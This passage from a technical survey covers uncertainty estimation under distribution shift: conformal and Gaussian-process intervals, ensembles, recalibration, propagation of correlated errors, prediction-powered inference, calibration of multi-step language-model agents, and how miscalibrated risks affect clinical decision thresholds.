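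Far from its training data, a Gaussian process gets its coverage by widening its intervals. On data from a ship's gas turbine at high speed, a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel covered every case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes and so useless to an engineer. With Matérn kernels, which allow rougher curves, coverage fell to 80% and the intervals were still 1.4 times the range. For the buildings, switching to Matérn kernels raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

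### Declining to answer

Under hard shift, weighted conformal prediction gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. An infinite interval is in effect an abstention, which is reasonable here because the calibration set contains no errors from the new region.

Its answers were not always reliable. It answered 3% of the cases for old concrete, about eight per run, and covered only 67% of those. It answered 63% of the cases for engines with the new fault and covered 97% of those, but its guarantee does not extend to concept shift.

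Under soft shift, the method has a guarantee if the weights are right, but it often abstained. It abstained on 76% of the yacht cases, where the calibration set had an effective sample size of 7, and on 54% of the building cases, where the effective sample size was 12. When the effective sample size was above 120, it abstained on at most 1% of cases. Lawal and colleagues had created the shift in six of the datasets, so they could also run the method with exact weights. It then abstained on 28% of cases, compared with 26% with estimated weights. Better estimates of the weights would therefore not have reduced abstentions, and the remedy is more calibration cases from the part of the range where the model will be used.

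### A sensor in winter and engines the model has already seen

The air-quality data come from a cheap device on an Italian city road, next to a certified analyser that measured the true carbon monoxide level. The models were trained on data from March to November 2004 to predict that level from the device's readings. In winter, at most 1.6% of the readings on any one input were outside the range of the training data, but cold weather and ageing sensors had changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading corresponded to.

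Average coverage fell to between 71% and 92%, depending on the method. The Gaussian processes did worst, probably because the winter readings resembled the training data, so their intervals did not widen. In a month-by-month check of one run, the plain Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of hours from December to March. All four methods in the check had covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from before December, so testing on those earlier months did not reveal the winter drop.

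The engine data show that a developer can lose coverage even when conditions don't change. The dataset, a NASA simulation, has a row of sensor readings for every cycle of every engine, and the models predict how many cycles an engine has left. Lawal and colleagues set aside either whole engines or random rows for calibration. Constant-width conformal intervals covered 96% of cases from new engines when calibrated on whole engines, but 90% when calibrated on random rows. Coverage in the worst band of remaining life fell from 90% to 78%.

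The random rows came from engines that were also in the training set. The model's errors on them were smaller than on a new engine, and the intervals were a quarter narrower. The same would happen with hospital records if one patient's visits were in both the training and calibration sets.

### Where ensembles lose their lead

Drug-discovery data drift naturally as chemists move from one family of compounds to the next. In *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a compound would have a desirable property, using the records of 15 laboratory tests at AstraZeneca, each covering about 5,000 to 92,000 compounds. They divided each test's records into five periods, trained models on the first one, two or three, used the next for calibration, and tested on the one after that.

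Eight of the tests measured general properties such as solubility, and their data changed little over time. With three training periods, an ensemble of 25 networks or a Bayesian network was the best calibrated on seven of these eight. The other seven tests came from particular drug projects, and their data changed much more. On these tests, the plain network and the ensemble were each best or tied for best on log loss in 13 of 21 comparisons, although the ensemble took far more computation to train.

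This looks like the opposite of the result for damaged photographs, where the ensemble's lead grew with the shift. Friesacher and colleagues suspect the cause is label shift, here a change in the share of desirable compounds. Blur makes an image unfamiliar, so the members of an ensemble may make different predictions for it. But when the share of desirable compounds changes, all the members have learned the old share from the same labels, so they can produce similar probabilities that are now wrong. As indirect support, the paper cites a study of the same data in which ensembles improved on plain networks when the models predicted the measured value instead of one of two labels. However, the project tests also had the largest changes in chemical structure, so these data cannot separate the two causes.

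The benefit of an ensemble also depends on how much of the model differs between its members. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. They trained only a simple classifier on each fixed network's output, as developers often do. An ensemble of five such classifiers helped somewhat under moderate cloud but left large errors, and for one network it made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. All five classifiers receive the same output from the pretrained network, so differences between their predictions cannot reflect information that the network has already lost. Ovadia and colleagues, who varied whole networks in their ensembles, similarly found that methods which vary only the last layer did little or nothing to improve confidence estimates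 on damaged photographs.

For blood pressure, an ensemble did react to new patients. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate blood pressure from the pulse signal that a light sensor picks up through the skin. The training data came from 1,158 people, and the tests included four outside datasets. On one of these, from patients with cardiovascular disease, a single network's average error for systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) rose by half, from 12.8 to 19.3 mmHg, while its stated uncertainty rose by only 15%, from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg.

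If the errors followed a normal distribution with that spread, the average error would be about 0.8 times the stated uncertainty, or 8.7 mmHg on familiar data and 10 mmHg on the new patients. The network was therefore already overconfident on familiar data, and became more so on the new patients. In an ensemble of five networks, the uncertainty from disagreement between them rose from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg on the new patients. The ensemble's interval score for 95% intervals was 131, compared with 193 for the single network (lower is better).

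### When recalibration on old data carries over

The results on recalibration seem to conflict. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images, and it changed the average calibration error of the satellite-trained networks from 40.0% to 40.3% under moderate cloud. Friesacher and colleagues found that recalibration helped on 8 of the 15 drug tests, and that it helped less when the compounds in the test period differed more from those in the calibration period.

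In the blood-pressure study, by contrast, recalibration on familiar patients often greatly improved the intervals for new ones. The largest gains were for networks that were trained only to minimise squared error and whose uncertainty estimates came only from dropout sampling. For one of these networks, the estimated uncertainty was about 1 mmHg when the average error was 12.5 mmHg. On the largest outside dataset, conformal correction improved its interval score from 825 to 174.

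These results are consistent with recalibration repairing only the faults that a model already has on familiar data. If a model's errors are twice as large as it states on both familiar and new data, the calibration set shows that its intervals should be twice as wide, and the correction works on both. If the model is miscalibrated only on new data, like the clinic's disease model, the calibration set shows nothing to correct. The satellite classifiers had a calibration error of only about 4% on clean images, so the fitted temperature changed little. The blood-pressure networks were badly overconfident on both familiar and new data, so recalibration had a fault to correct.

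Even there, the corrected score of 174 on new patients was more than twice the 81 on familiar ones. Moulaeifard and colleagues also found that recalibration made results much worse for ensembles trained on squared error and tested on the patients with cardiovascular disease. The outside datasets differed from the training data in several ways, including the patients, the sensors and the length of the recordings, so the study cannot show which difference caused which failure.

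### Confidence under cloud

The satellite study has the most extreme failures. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, so no model could be expected to identify much, but a well-calibrated model would have low confidence in its predictions. Instead, nearly all of the networks became more overconfident, and their calibration errors under the heaviest cloud ranged from 32% to 82%.

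Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. The Gaussian process is therefore a poor choice if most images are clear.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried abstention, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. On clean images, this raised the accuracy of the rest. The gain shrank to zero as damage to the images increased, and it became slightly negative for a few networks. A person who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would have missed most of the errors.

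Networks pretrained on satellite pictures were as accurate and well calibrated on clean images as networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, but they were more overconfident under every kind of damage. This may be because their internal values changed less when an image was damaged, so the classifier received almost the same input and its confidence stayed high. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 networks, and one satellite-trained network, Panopticon, had stable internal values but the least overconfidence of all. The two groups also differed in size and design. Since the pretrained networks stayed fixed throughout, the results may not hold for networks that developers retrain in full.

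### Choosing a method in advance

A developer usually has to choose a method and its settings before seeing any outcomes from the new conditions. To test how well this works for settings, Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on held-out training data and compared the improvement there with the improvement on the test cases. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.33 without a shift and 0.40 under soft shift, but only 0.04 under hard shift, where the tuned version beat the default 49% of the time. Tuning could still have a large effect in individual cases. The kernel that looked best on the training data made the conformal Gaussian process's interval score five times as bad for the ship's turbine and 60% better for the buildings.

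Choosing between methods is also difficult. None of the 11 methods that always give an answer had the best interval score on more than two of the seven datasets under hard shift. A statistical test showed no consistent difference between them, but seven datasets are too few to rule one out. In Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, variational inference was the most robust method on shifted images of handwritten digits. However, it was hard to get working on larger problems and was the worst method on the adverts.

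Calibration rankings seem especially likely to change when conditions do. If one network was more accurate than another on clean satellite images, it was also more accurate under moderate cloud about 70% of the time. The better-calibrated network stayed better calibrated only about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Reducing the training data had a similar but milder effect. When Lehmann and colleagues used 1% of the training data instead of 75%, about 88% of pairs of networks kept their order on accuracy and 64% on calibration.

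Imitating the expected shift with old data is a partial remedy. For example, developers can train a method on the cooler hours at a power plant and test it on the hottest ones on record. This shows how the method performs under one past shift, but the next may be different. In the drug data, each test period was later than the training data, as it would be in use, yet only 7 of the 15 laboratory tests had a method that stayed among the best on log loss at all three points in time. Friesacher and colleagues conclude that developers should repeat the comparison whenever new results arrive.

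## Carrying uncertainty through sums, pipelines and repeated predictions

A prediction is often an input to another calculation. A hospital may predict how long each patient will stay, use the results to forecast demand for beds, and use that forecast to arrange places elsewhere. If each step passes on only its best guess, the next step uses it as if it were certain.

Suppose a ward has 20 beds, and tomorrow's demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 3. There is a 25% chance that demand will exceed 20, and the average overflow is 0.45 patients. A planner who knows only the best guess of 18 would expect no overflow. That estimate leaves out the range of outcomes and also gets the average overflow wrong, because spare beds on quiet days do not reduce the overflow on busy days.

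### Three ways to propagate uncertainty

Let x be the uncertain input, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let g(x) be the result of the next step. For the ward, g(x) is the larger of x − 20 and zero.

Linear approximation replaces g with a straight line through its value at μ:

standard deviation of g(x) ≈ |slope of g at μ| × σ

With several inputs, the variance is approximately Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ), where gᵢ is the slope with respect to input i. The method is fast, and it is exact when g is linear. It fails when the slope changes within the plausible range of inputs. The ward's overflow has a slope of zero at 18, so the approximation gives an overflow of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.

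Moment matching calculates the mean and variance of the result, then passes on a normal distribution with those values:

mean m = ∫ g(x) p(x) dx
variance = ∫ (g(x) − m)² p(x) dx

For the ward, this gives the correct mean of 0.45 and standard deviation of 1.08. The method fails when the true distribution is far from a bell curve. Here the bell curve gives a one-in-three chance of a negative overflow. It also gives a 0.05% chance of more than four surplus patients, but the true figure is 2.3%.

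Monte Carlo sampling makes no assumption about the shape of g:

1. Draw a value for each input from its distribution.
2. Run the whole calculation with those values and record the result.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the recorded results as the distribution of the output.

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so studying rare events takes many runs. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not occurring in 1,000 runs. More runs do not help if the draws come from the wrong distribution. A common mistake is to draw each input independently when their errors are linked.

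### Errors that do not average out

Suppose n predictions each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The table shows the standard deviation of the mean when σ is 10.

| Correlation between errors | 1 prediction | 100 predictions | 10,000 predictions |
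|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Independent errors tend to cancel in an average. But if each prediction has a standard deviation of 10 and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the mean never falls below about 7, however many predictions are averaged. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to overlook, makes the standard deviation of a 10,000-case average about 22 times what the formula for independent errors gives.

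Predictions from one model usually have correlated errors because they share its epistemic error. If the model overestimates the effect of diabetes on length of stay, it does so for every patient with diabetes. Suppose the variance of 100 for each patient consists of 50 from aleatoric error, which is independent between patients, and 50 from epistemic error, which is the same for all of them. The variance of the mean is then 50/n + 50, which gives the values in the row for a correlation of 0.5.

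This division does not always hold. An outbreak of infection is a random event that lengthens many stays at once, while a model's error about a rare disease affects only a few patients. With an ensemble, a developer can preserve the links between cases by calculating the total separately for each member and measuring how much the totals differ. Calculating a variance for each patient and adding the variances together would lose those links.

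Shared error affects comparisons less than sums because it partly cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. The error in the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of each prediction's error and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If σ is 10, the standard deviation of the difference is about 14 when the errors are independent and 10 when their correlation is 0.5. A model can therefore be badly wrong about the average stay and still be useful for deciding which of two patients will probably leave first.

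### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

A small labelled sample can measure the part of the error that does not average out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for estimating averages, medians and regression coefficients. For an average, it starts from an identity. If f(X) is the prediction and Y the true outcome,

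average of Y = average of f(X) − average of (f(X) − Y)

We can estimate the first average on the right from N cases that have only predictions, and the second from n cases that also have true outcomes. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

standard error = √(σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n)

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the predictions and σ_e that of the errors f(X) − Y.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 10,000 patients and predicts "yes" for 30% of them. The predictions have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46, so treating them as correct gives a standard error of 0.46/√10,000, or about 0.005, and a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.31. In 100 other cases with known answers, the model wrongly predicts "yes" seven times and "no" twice, so its predictions are 0.05 too high on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.3. The corrected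 estimate is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, with a standard error of √(0.005² + 0.03²), or about 0.03, and a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.31.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled cases. A million more predictions would leave the standard error at 0.03, while 300 more labels would halve it. The predictions still help, because without them the standard error would be 0.043, and lowering it to 0.03 would take about 200 labels in total.

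Angelopoulos's group tested the method on real data by hiding most of the known outcomes. In every application, the interval computed by treating predictions as known outcomes did not contain the true value. The table shows the number of labels needed to establish a finding, for example that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

| Question | With predictions | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|
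| Are certain chemical changes to proteins more common in disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Is median gene expression in yeast above a set level? | 764 | 900 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in true outcomes that the predictions explain. Very poor predictions can make the original method worse than using the labels alone, because σ_e then exceeds the standard deviation of the outcomes. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, and is essentially never worse than either approach. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error from 0.030 to 0.027.

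The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. If the 100 labelled patients came from an old hospital, and the model's "yes" rate at the new one were 0.05 too low instead of too high, the true figure would be 0.35, but the correction would lower the estimate from 0.30 to 0.25. The interval would not reflect this error. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift with known importance weights and to label shift, but neither extension covers concept shift. They used the label-shift version to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013.

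The method also assumes that the model was not trained on the labelled cases, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. When there is only one small labelled set, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, train on some of the cases and measure errors on the rest, then rotate the groups. They found that this gave consistently more precise estimates than setting aside one fixed part for training. All these versions correct the overall figure, but they do not show a doctor which patients' predictions are wrong.

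### When a model feeds on its own output

Errors can also accumulate within one long prediction. To simulate where a robot will be in 100 steps, a model predicts the next position, then uses that prediction as the input for the following one, so any error carries over into the next step.

Suppose each step adds a random movement to the robot's position, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. These movements partly cancel, so after 100 steps their combined standard deviation is 10 cm. Suppose also that five equally plausible models give different estimates of a steady drift: −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 cm per step. The drift does not cancel, so after 100 steps the average positions predicted by the models range from −20 to 20 cm, with a standard deviation of about 14 cm. The total standard deviation is √(10² + 14²), or about 17 cm.

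A simulation that picks one of the five models at random for every step would miss most of the uncertainty due to drift. The drifts would largely cancel, contributing only 1.4 cm to a total uncertainty of 10.1 cm. But the real robot has a single, unknown drift, so each simulated path should use the same model from start to finish.

PETS, a method for controlling robots from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, can do this:

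1. Train five neural networks on resampled versions of the robot's past movements. Each network predicts a distribution for the next state, given the current state and an action.
2. For a candidate sequence of actions, start 20 simulated paths from the current state and assign each to one network.
3. At each step of a path, draw the next state from its network's distribution.
4. Average the reward over the paths, and repeat for other action sequences.
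5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the real result and plan again.

Variation among paths simulated with the same network measures aleatoric uncertainty, and differences between the networks' average paths measure epistemic uncertainty. Weather services similarly run many simulations to see how far plausible forecasts diverge.

On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS matched methods that learn without a predictive model, with an eighth of the data used by one and 1/125 of the data used by another. Chua and colleagues also compared ways of propagating the uncertainty. Moment matching was competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah. Overall, the choice of propagation method made only a small difference, and representing both kinds of uncertainty in the networks mattered more. One likely reason is that the robot observes its true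 state after every action, so errors have less time to build up than they could in a long forecast without new observations.

A simulated path that drifts is also likely to reach states that differ from the training data. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance is arbitrary in such states.

### Errors over an agent's many steps

A language-model agent works on a task in steps, such as searching, running a program and reading the output, and each step depends on the earlier ones. If every step succeeds independently with probability p and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The length at which this chance falls to s is

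t = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks that models complete.

They also tested its assumption of constant accuracy by having models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a supplied list. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. The best of these in 2025,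 GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

Checking intermediate steps can also prevent errors from compounding. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model calculates MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through a long chain of dependent tool calls with a 196-step transcript. One wrong bit would make the result wrong, so the method repeats each basic operation and takes the most common answer. *LEAD* (2026) divides long puzzles into parts and checks each move by looking a few steps ahead.

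### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated task

An obvious way to estimate an agent's chance of success is to multiply its confidence over all the steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that this can fail even when every step is perfectly calibrated. If two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

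P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two steps each have a 50% chance of success, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, which is correct only if the steps are independent. If both need the same coin toss to land heads, the chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents have up to 50 steps to carry out chores. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no error, but 62% of runs had none. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors cluster in the same runs, so more runs are free of errors than the multiplication predicts.

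When steps tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying their true accuracies underestimates the chance that the whole chain succeeds. This dependence therefore cannot explain why agents overestimate their chances. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the main cause of overestimation was overconfidence at each step, which multiplication amplified. Calibration errors rose from 16% to 20% for single answers to 36% to 53% for whole chains.

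Asking the agent directly for its chance of completing the task also gave poor results. In ALFWorld, Qwen's estimates were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten, errors that partly cancel in an average over all steps. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going near step 50 are mostly failures, but the agent does not lower its estimate enough. A formula using only the step number predicted success better than the agent did. Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on questions that require several searches, was overconfident throughout, by 25 points early and 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 estimates.

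Confidence was often high even for mistaken actions. In the ALFWorld runs where Qwen made an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's mean confidence in that action was 86%. Only 10% of those runs still succeeded.

### Passing doubt from one step to the next

Suppose an agent judges two readings of a request equally likely, a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Once it picks Paris, it is certain which hotel to book, but the booking is still as uncertain as the choice of city. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases like this, where a later component receives a decision without the uncertainty behind it. The paper proposes attaching a representation of that uncertainty, taken from the model's internal state, to whatever the agent passes on.

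Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

entropy of a decision = average entropy once the earlier decisions are fixed + mutual information with the earlier decisions

For the hotel, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.69, the entropy of a fair coin toss. Calculating the second term exactly would require exploring every sequence of decisions, so UProp samples complete runs, with several alternative decisions at each step, and estimates the term from how much the alternatives differ. In the group's tests, UProp improved the AUC for telling successes from failures by 2.3 to 11 percentage points over methods that treat each step separately.

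Propagation did less well in a broader comparison, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026), which tested five models on four sets of tasks such as changing airline bookings. It did not include UProp but adapted an earlier propagation method. The best version of that method had an average AUC of 0.43 on three of the four sets, which is worse than guessing. The performance of scores based on the probabilities of the model's words depended heavily on how the scores combined the steps. For one model on telephone support tasks, averaging over the steps gave an AUC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23.

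Two simpler approaches did better on average. One asks the model to judge its own completed run (average AUC 0.69), and the other runs the whole task three more times and compares the actions (0.71). These figures are optimistic because they use the best variant for each model and task set. No approach worked everywhere, and the margins of error were wide because the task sets were small. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a predictor of success on signals from across the whole run, without modelling how uncertainty spreads. This requires past runs with known outcomes.

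Repeating a task is also impractical when the agent's actions have real effects, such as sending a payment. The same mistake can occur in all the repeated runs.

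## How miscalibrated confidence changes decisions

A wrong probability does harm when it leads someone to a worse decision. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient now or wait. Treating someone who does not have the disease is a false alarm, with cost F. Failing to treat someone who does is a miss, with cost M. If the patient's risk is p,

expected loss from treating = (1 − p) × F
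expected loss from waiting = p × M

Treating has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

F, the harm from a false alarm, and M, the harm from a miss, include only what the wrong decision adds. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote utilities for colorectal cancer of −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for a detected one and −1 for an unnecessary procedure. M is therefore 100 − 11 = 89 and F is 1, so the threshold, F/(F + M), is 1/90, or 1.1%.

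Suppose treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and waiting when a patient is sick has a loss of 19. Treatment then has the lower expected loss when the risk of disease is above 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. If a model predicts a risk of 0.03 for patients whose true rate is 0.08, the doctor waits, and the expected loss is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 per patient. Treating them would have reduced it to 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, so the miscalibration adds 0.60 to the expected loss per patient.

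In general, if the stated risk and the true rate q are on opposite sides of the threshold t, the avoidable loss is |q − t| × (F + M). If they are on the same side, it is zero.

| Stated risk | True rate | Decision | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | Wait | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | Wait | 5.00 |
| 0.049 | 0.051 | Wait | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | Treat | 0 |

Understating a patient's risk by 30 percentage points does no harm if the doctor would treat the patient anyway. But if the same model guided a decision where misses and false alarms were equally harmful, the treatment threshold would be 0.5, and patients with a true risk of 0.70 would wrongly go untreated because the model put their risk at 0.40. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is the same in both uses, so it cannot be used to predict how much harm the model will do.

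### Net benefit

Net benefit measures the value of a model's decisions at a chosen threshold. For n patients, it is

net benefit = (true positives)/n − [t/(1 − t)] × (false positives)/n

The weight t/(1 − t) equals F/M, so at a threshold of 0.05, 19 false alarms cancel out the benefit of one detected case. Rothblum and Yona call a model clinically harmful if, at some threshold, it has a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, since neither policy needs a model.

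Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model puts 400 patients in a high-risk group, where 56 are ill (14%), and 600 in a low-risk group, where 24 are ill (4%). If its risk estimates are correct, the doctor treats the 400, and the net benefit is 0.056 − 0.344/19 = 0.038. Treating everyone gives 0.080 − 0.920/19 = 0.032, and treating no one gives 0. Using the model is therefore slightly better than treating everyone.

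If the model instead predicts 4.5% and 1% for the same two groups, it still ranks the patients just as well, so its AUC is unchanged. But both figures are below the threshold, so the doctor treats no one, which is worse than treating everyone without a model.

### Calibration for the decisions people make

Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible labels. A classifier for seven skin conditions outputs seven probabilities, and someone would have to check the outcomes for every combination of probabilities it can produce. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

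*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement called decision calibration. For example, a clinic may either treat a lesion or leave it alone. Its loss function, which scores how bad each action is for each condition, divides the model's predictions into those that lead to treatment and those that do not. Within each group, the average predicted probability of every condition must match how often that condition occurs. Decision calibration requires this for every division that some loss function could produce, given a limited number of actions.

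This guarantees that a clinic can calculate its average loss in advance from the predictions alone, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never. It also guarantees that the clinic cannot lower that loss by adopting the decision rule that suits another clinic's costs.

The recalibration algorithm searches for the way of dividing the cases into groups that makes predictions and outcomes differ most, shifts the predictions in each group by the average difference, and repeats. The number of labelled cases it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of labels and actions. In one test, a network identified skin conditions with about 90% accuracy, but treatment decisions based on its probabilities generally led to much higher losses than the probabilities implied. After recalibration, expected and actual losses nearly matched. On photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the improvement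 was smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, though it needs a manageable number of cases. Zhao and colleagues use an approximation that ordinary training methods can handle. They warn that the guarantees apply to a clinic's average over many patients, so the clinic cannot promise any one patient a low expected loss.

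### Does uncertainty about a probability matter?

The threshold rule uses a single number for the risk. Suppose the model's developers are unsure of that number and have a whole distribution of plausible risks. The two expected losses are straight-line functions of p, so averaging them over the distribution gives

(1 − average p) × F and (average p) × M

According to one argument, only the average risk matters for a one-off decision, so an interval around it is irrelevant. On this view, if a 6% risk justifies treatment, a patient whose risk is certainly 6% and a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 1% or 11% should both be treated.

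The argument is correct for someone who minimises expected loss and must act now. But most models give the risk from a single best-fitting equation, which can differ from that average. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, so he would choose a biopsy, but the average over models refitted to resampled data is 0.047, which is below his threshold.

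The drop in the estimated risk is a little surprising. If the refitted models' log-odds were spread evenly around the original estimate, the average risk would be higher than 0.051, because the S-shaped curve is steeper above that point than below. The median of the refitted risks was only 0.043, so most of those models gave the man a lower risk than the original did. The recommendation therefore depends on trusting the refitted models over the original equation. The choice makes little difference to the expected loss. With losses of 1 and 19, a biopsy at a true risk of 0.047 would add 0.003 × 20 = 0.06.

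Uncertainty matters more when the doctor can collect more information before deciding. Treating either of the two 6% patients has an expected loss of 0.94. If a patient's risk is certainly 6%, the doctor has nothing more to learn about it. For the other patient, suppose a further test would show whether the risk is 1% or 11%. At 1% the doctor would wait, with an expected loss of 0.19, and at 11% the doctor would treat, with a loss of 0.89. The average is 0.54, so the test is worth up to 0.94 − 0.54 = 0.40.

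Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution falls on each side of the threshold, and considering further tests if the split is, say, 60% to 40%. The split is easy to calculate but ignores how far the possible risks are from the threshold. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be 4.9% or 5.1%, the split is even, but finding out which is correct would be worth only 0.01.

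### Planning for a miscalibrated model

Rothblum and Yona show how a doctor can choose a threshold that protects against the worst case when all the doctor knows about a model is that its probabilities may be wrong by up to α. Their threshold minimises the largest possible regret, which is the loss that a better threshold would have avoided.

The main result for low thresholds follows from comparing two mistakes. If the model states a risk s, the true rate could be as high as s + α. Waiting could then cost (s + α − t) × (F + M) more than treating. The true rate could also be as low as s − α, or zero if s is smaller than α. In the latter case, treating could cost t × (F + M) more than waiting. These two regrets are equal when s + α − t = t, so the new threshold is

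s = 2t − α, for t between α/2 and α

With t = 0.05 and α = 0.06, the doctor should treat patients with stated risks above 0.04. If α is 0.10 or more, the doctor should treat everyone. If α is 0.05 or less, the threshold stays at 0.05, because the possible errors are equally large in both directions. The formula is reversed for thresholds close to 1.

This protection is limited. For the patients with a stated risk of 0.03 and a true rate of 0.08, an error of 5 percentage points, the rule would recommend treatment only if the doctor had allowed for errors of more than 7 points.

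Rothblum and Yona tested a related rule, which lowers or raises the decision threshold based on the average calibration error, on 2,159 patients with brain injuries. When the training set was small, the rule improved net benefit. With more training data, assuming a large error made decisions too cautious and reduced net benefit. They also examined patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, which the model did not use as a variable. At some thresholds, using the model for this group was worse than having no model, and allowing for an average error of 0.2 removed almost all of that harm. The training data included patients with and without oxygen loss, so this is evidence about a neglected subgroup rather than a new hospital. The rule also requires someone to guess the size of the error in advance.

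### Prediction sets for cautious decisions

Calibrated probabilities suit a decision-maker who wants the best average result. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider one who instead wants a guarantee that the result will reach a stated level with probability 1 − α. They prove that prediction sets contain all the information this person needs. The best policy is to choose the action with the best worst-case result across the labels in a well-designed set.

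Their main test used chest X-rays and the following utilities, which they drew up with the help of AI.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of being normal, 12% of having COVID-19, 5% of pneumonia and 3% of lung opacity. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility, 8.0, compared with 4.8 for ordering more tests. But a cautious doctor compares the worst result of each action within the set "normal or COVID-19", which has a 92% chance of containing the true diagnosis. The worst result has a utility of 0 for doing nothing and 4 for more tests, which is higher than for any other action, so the doctor orders tests.

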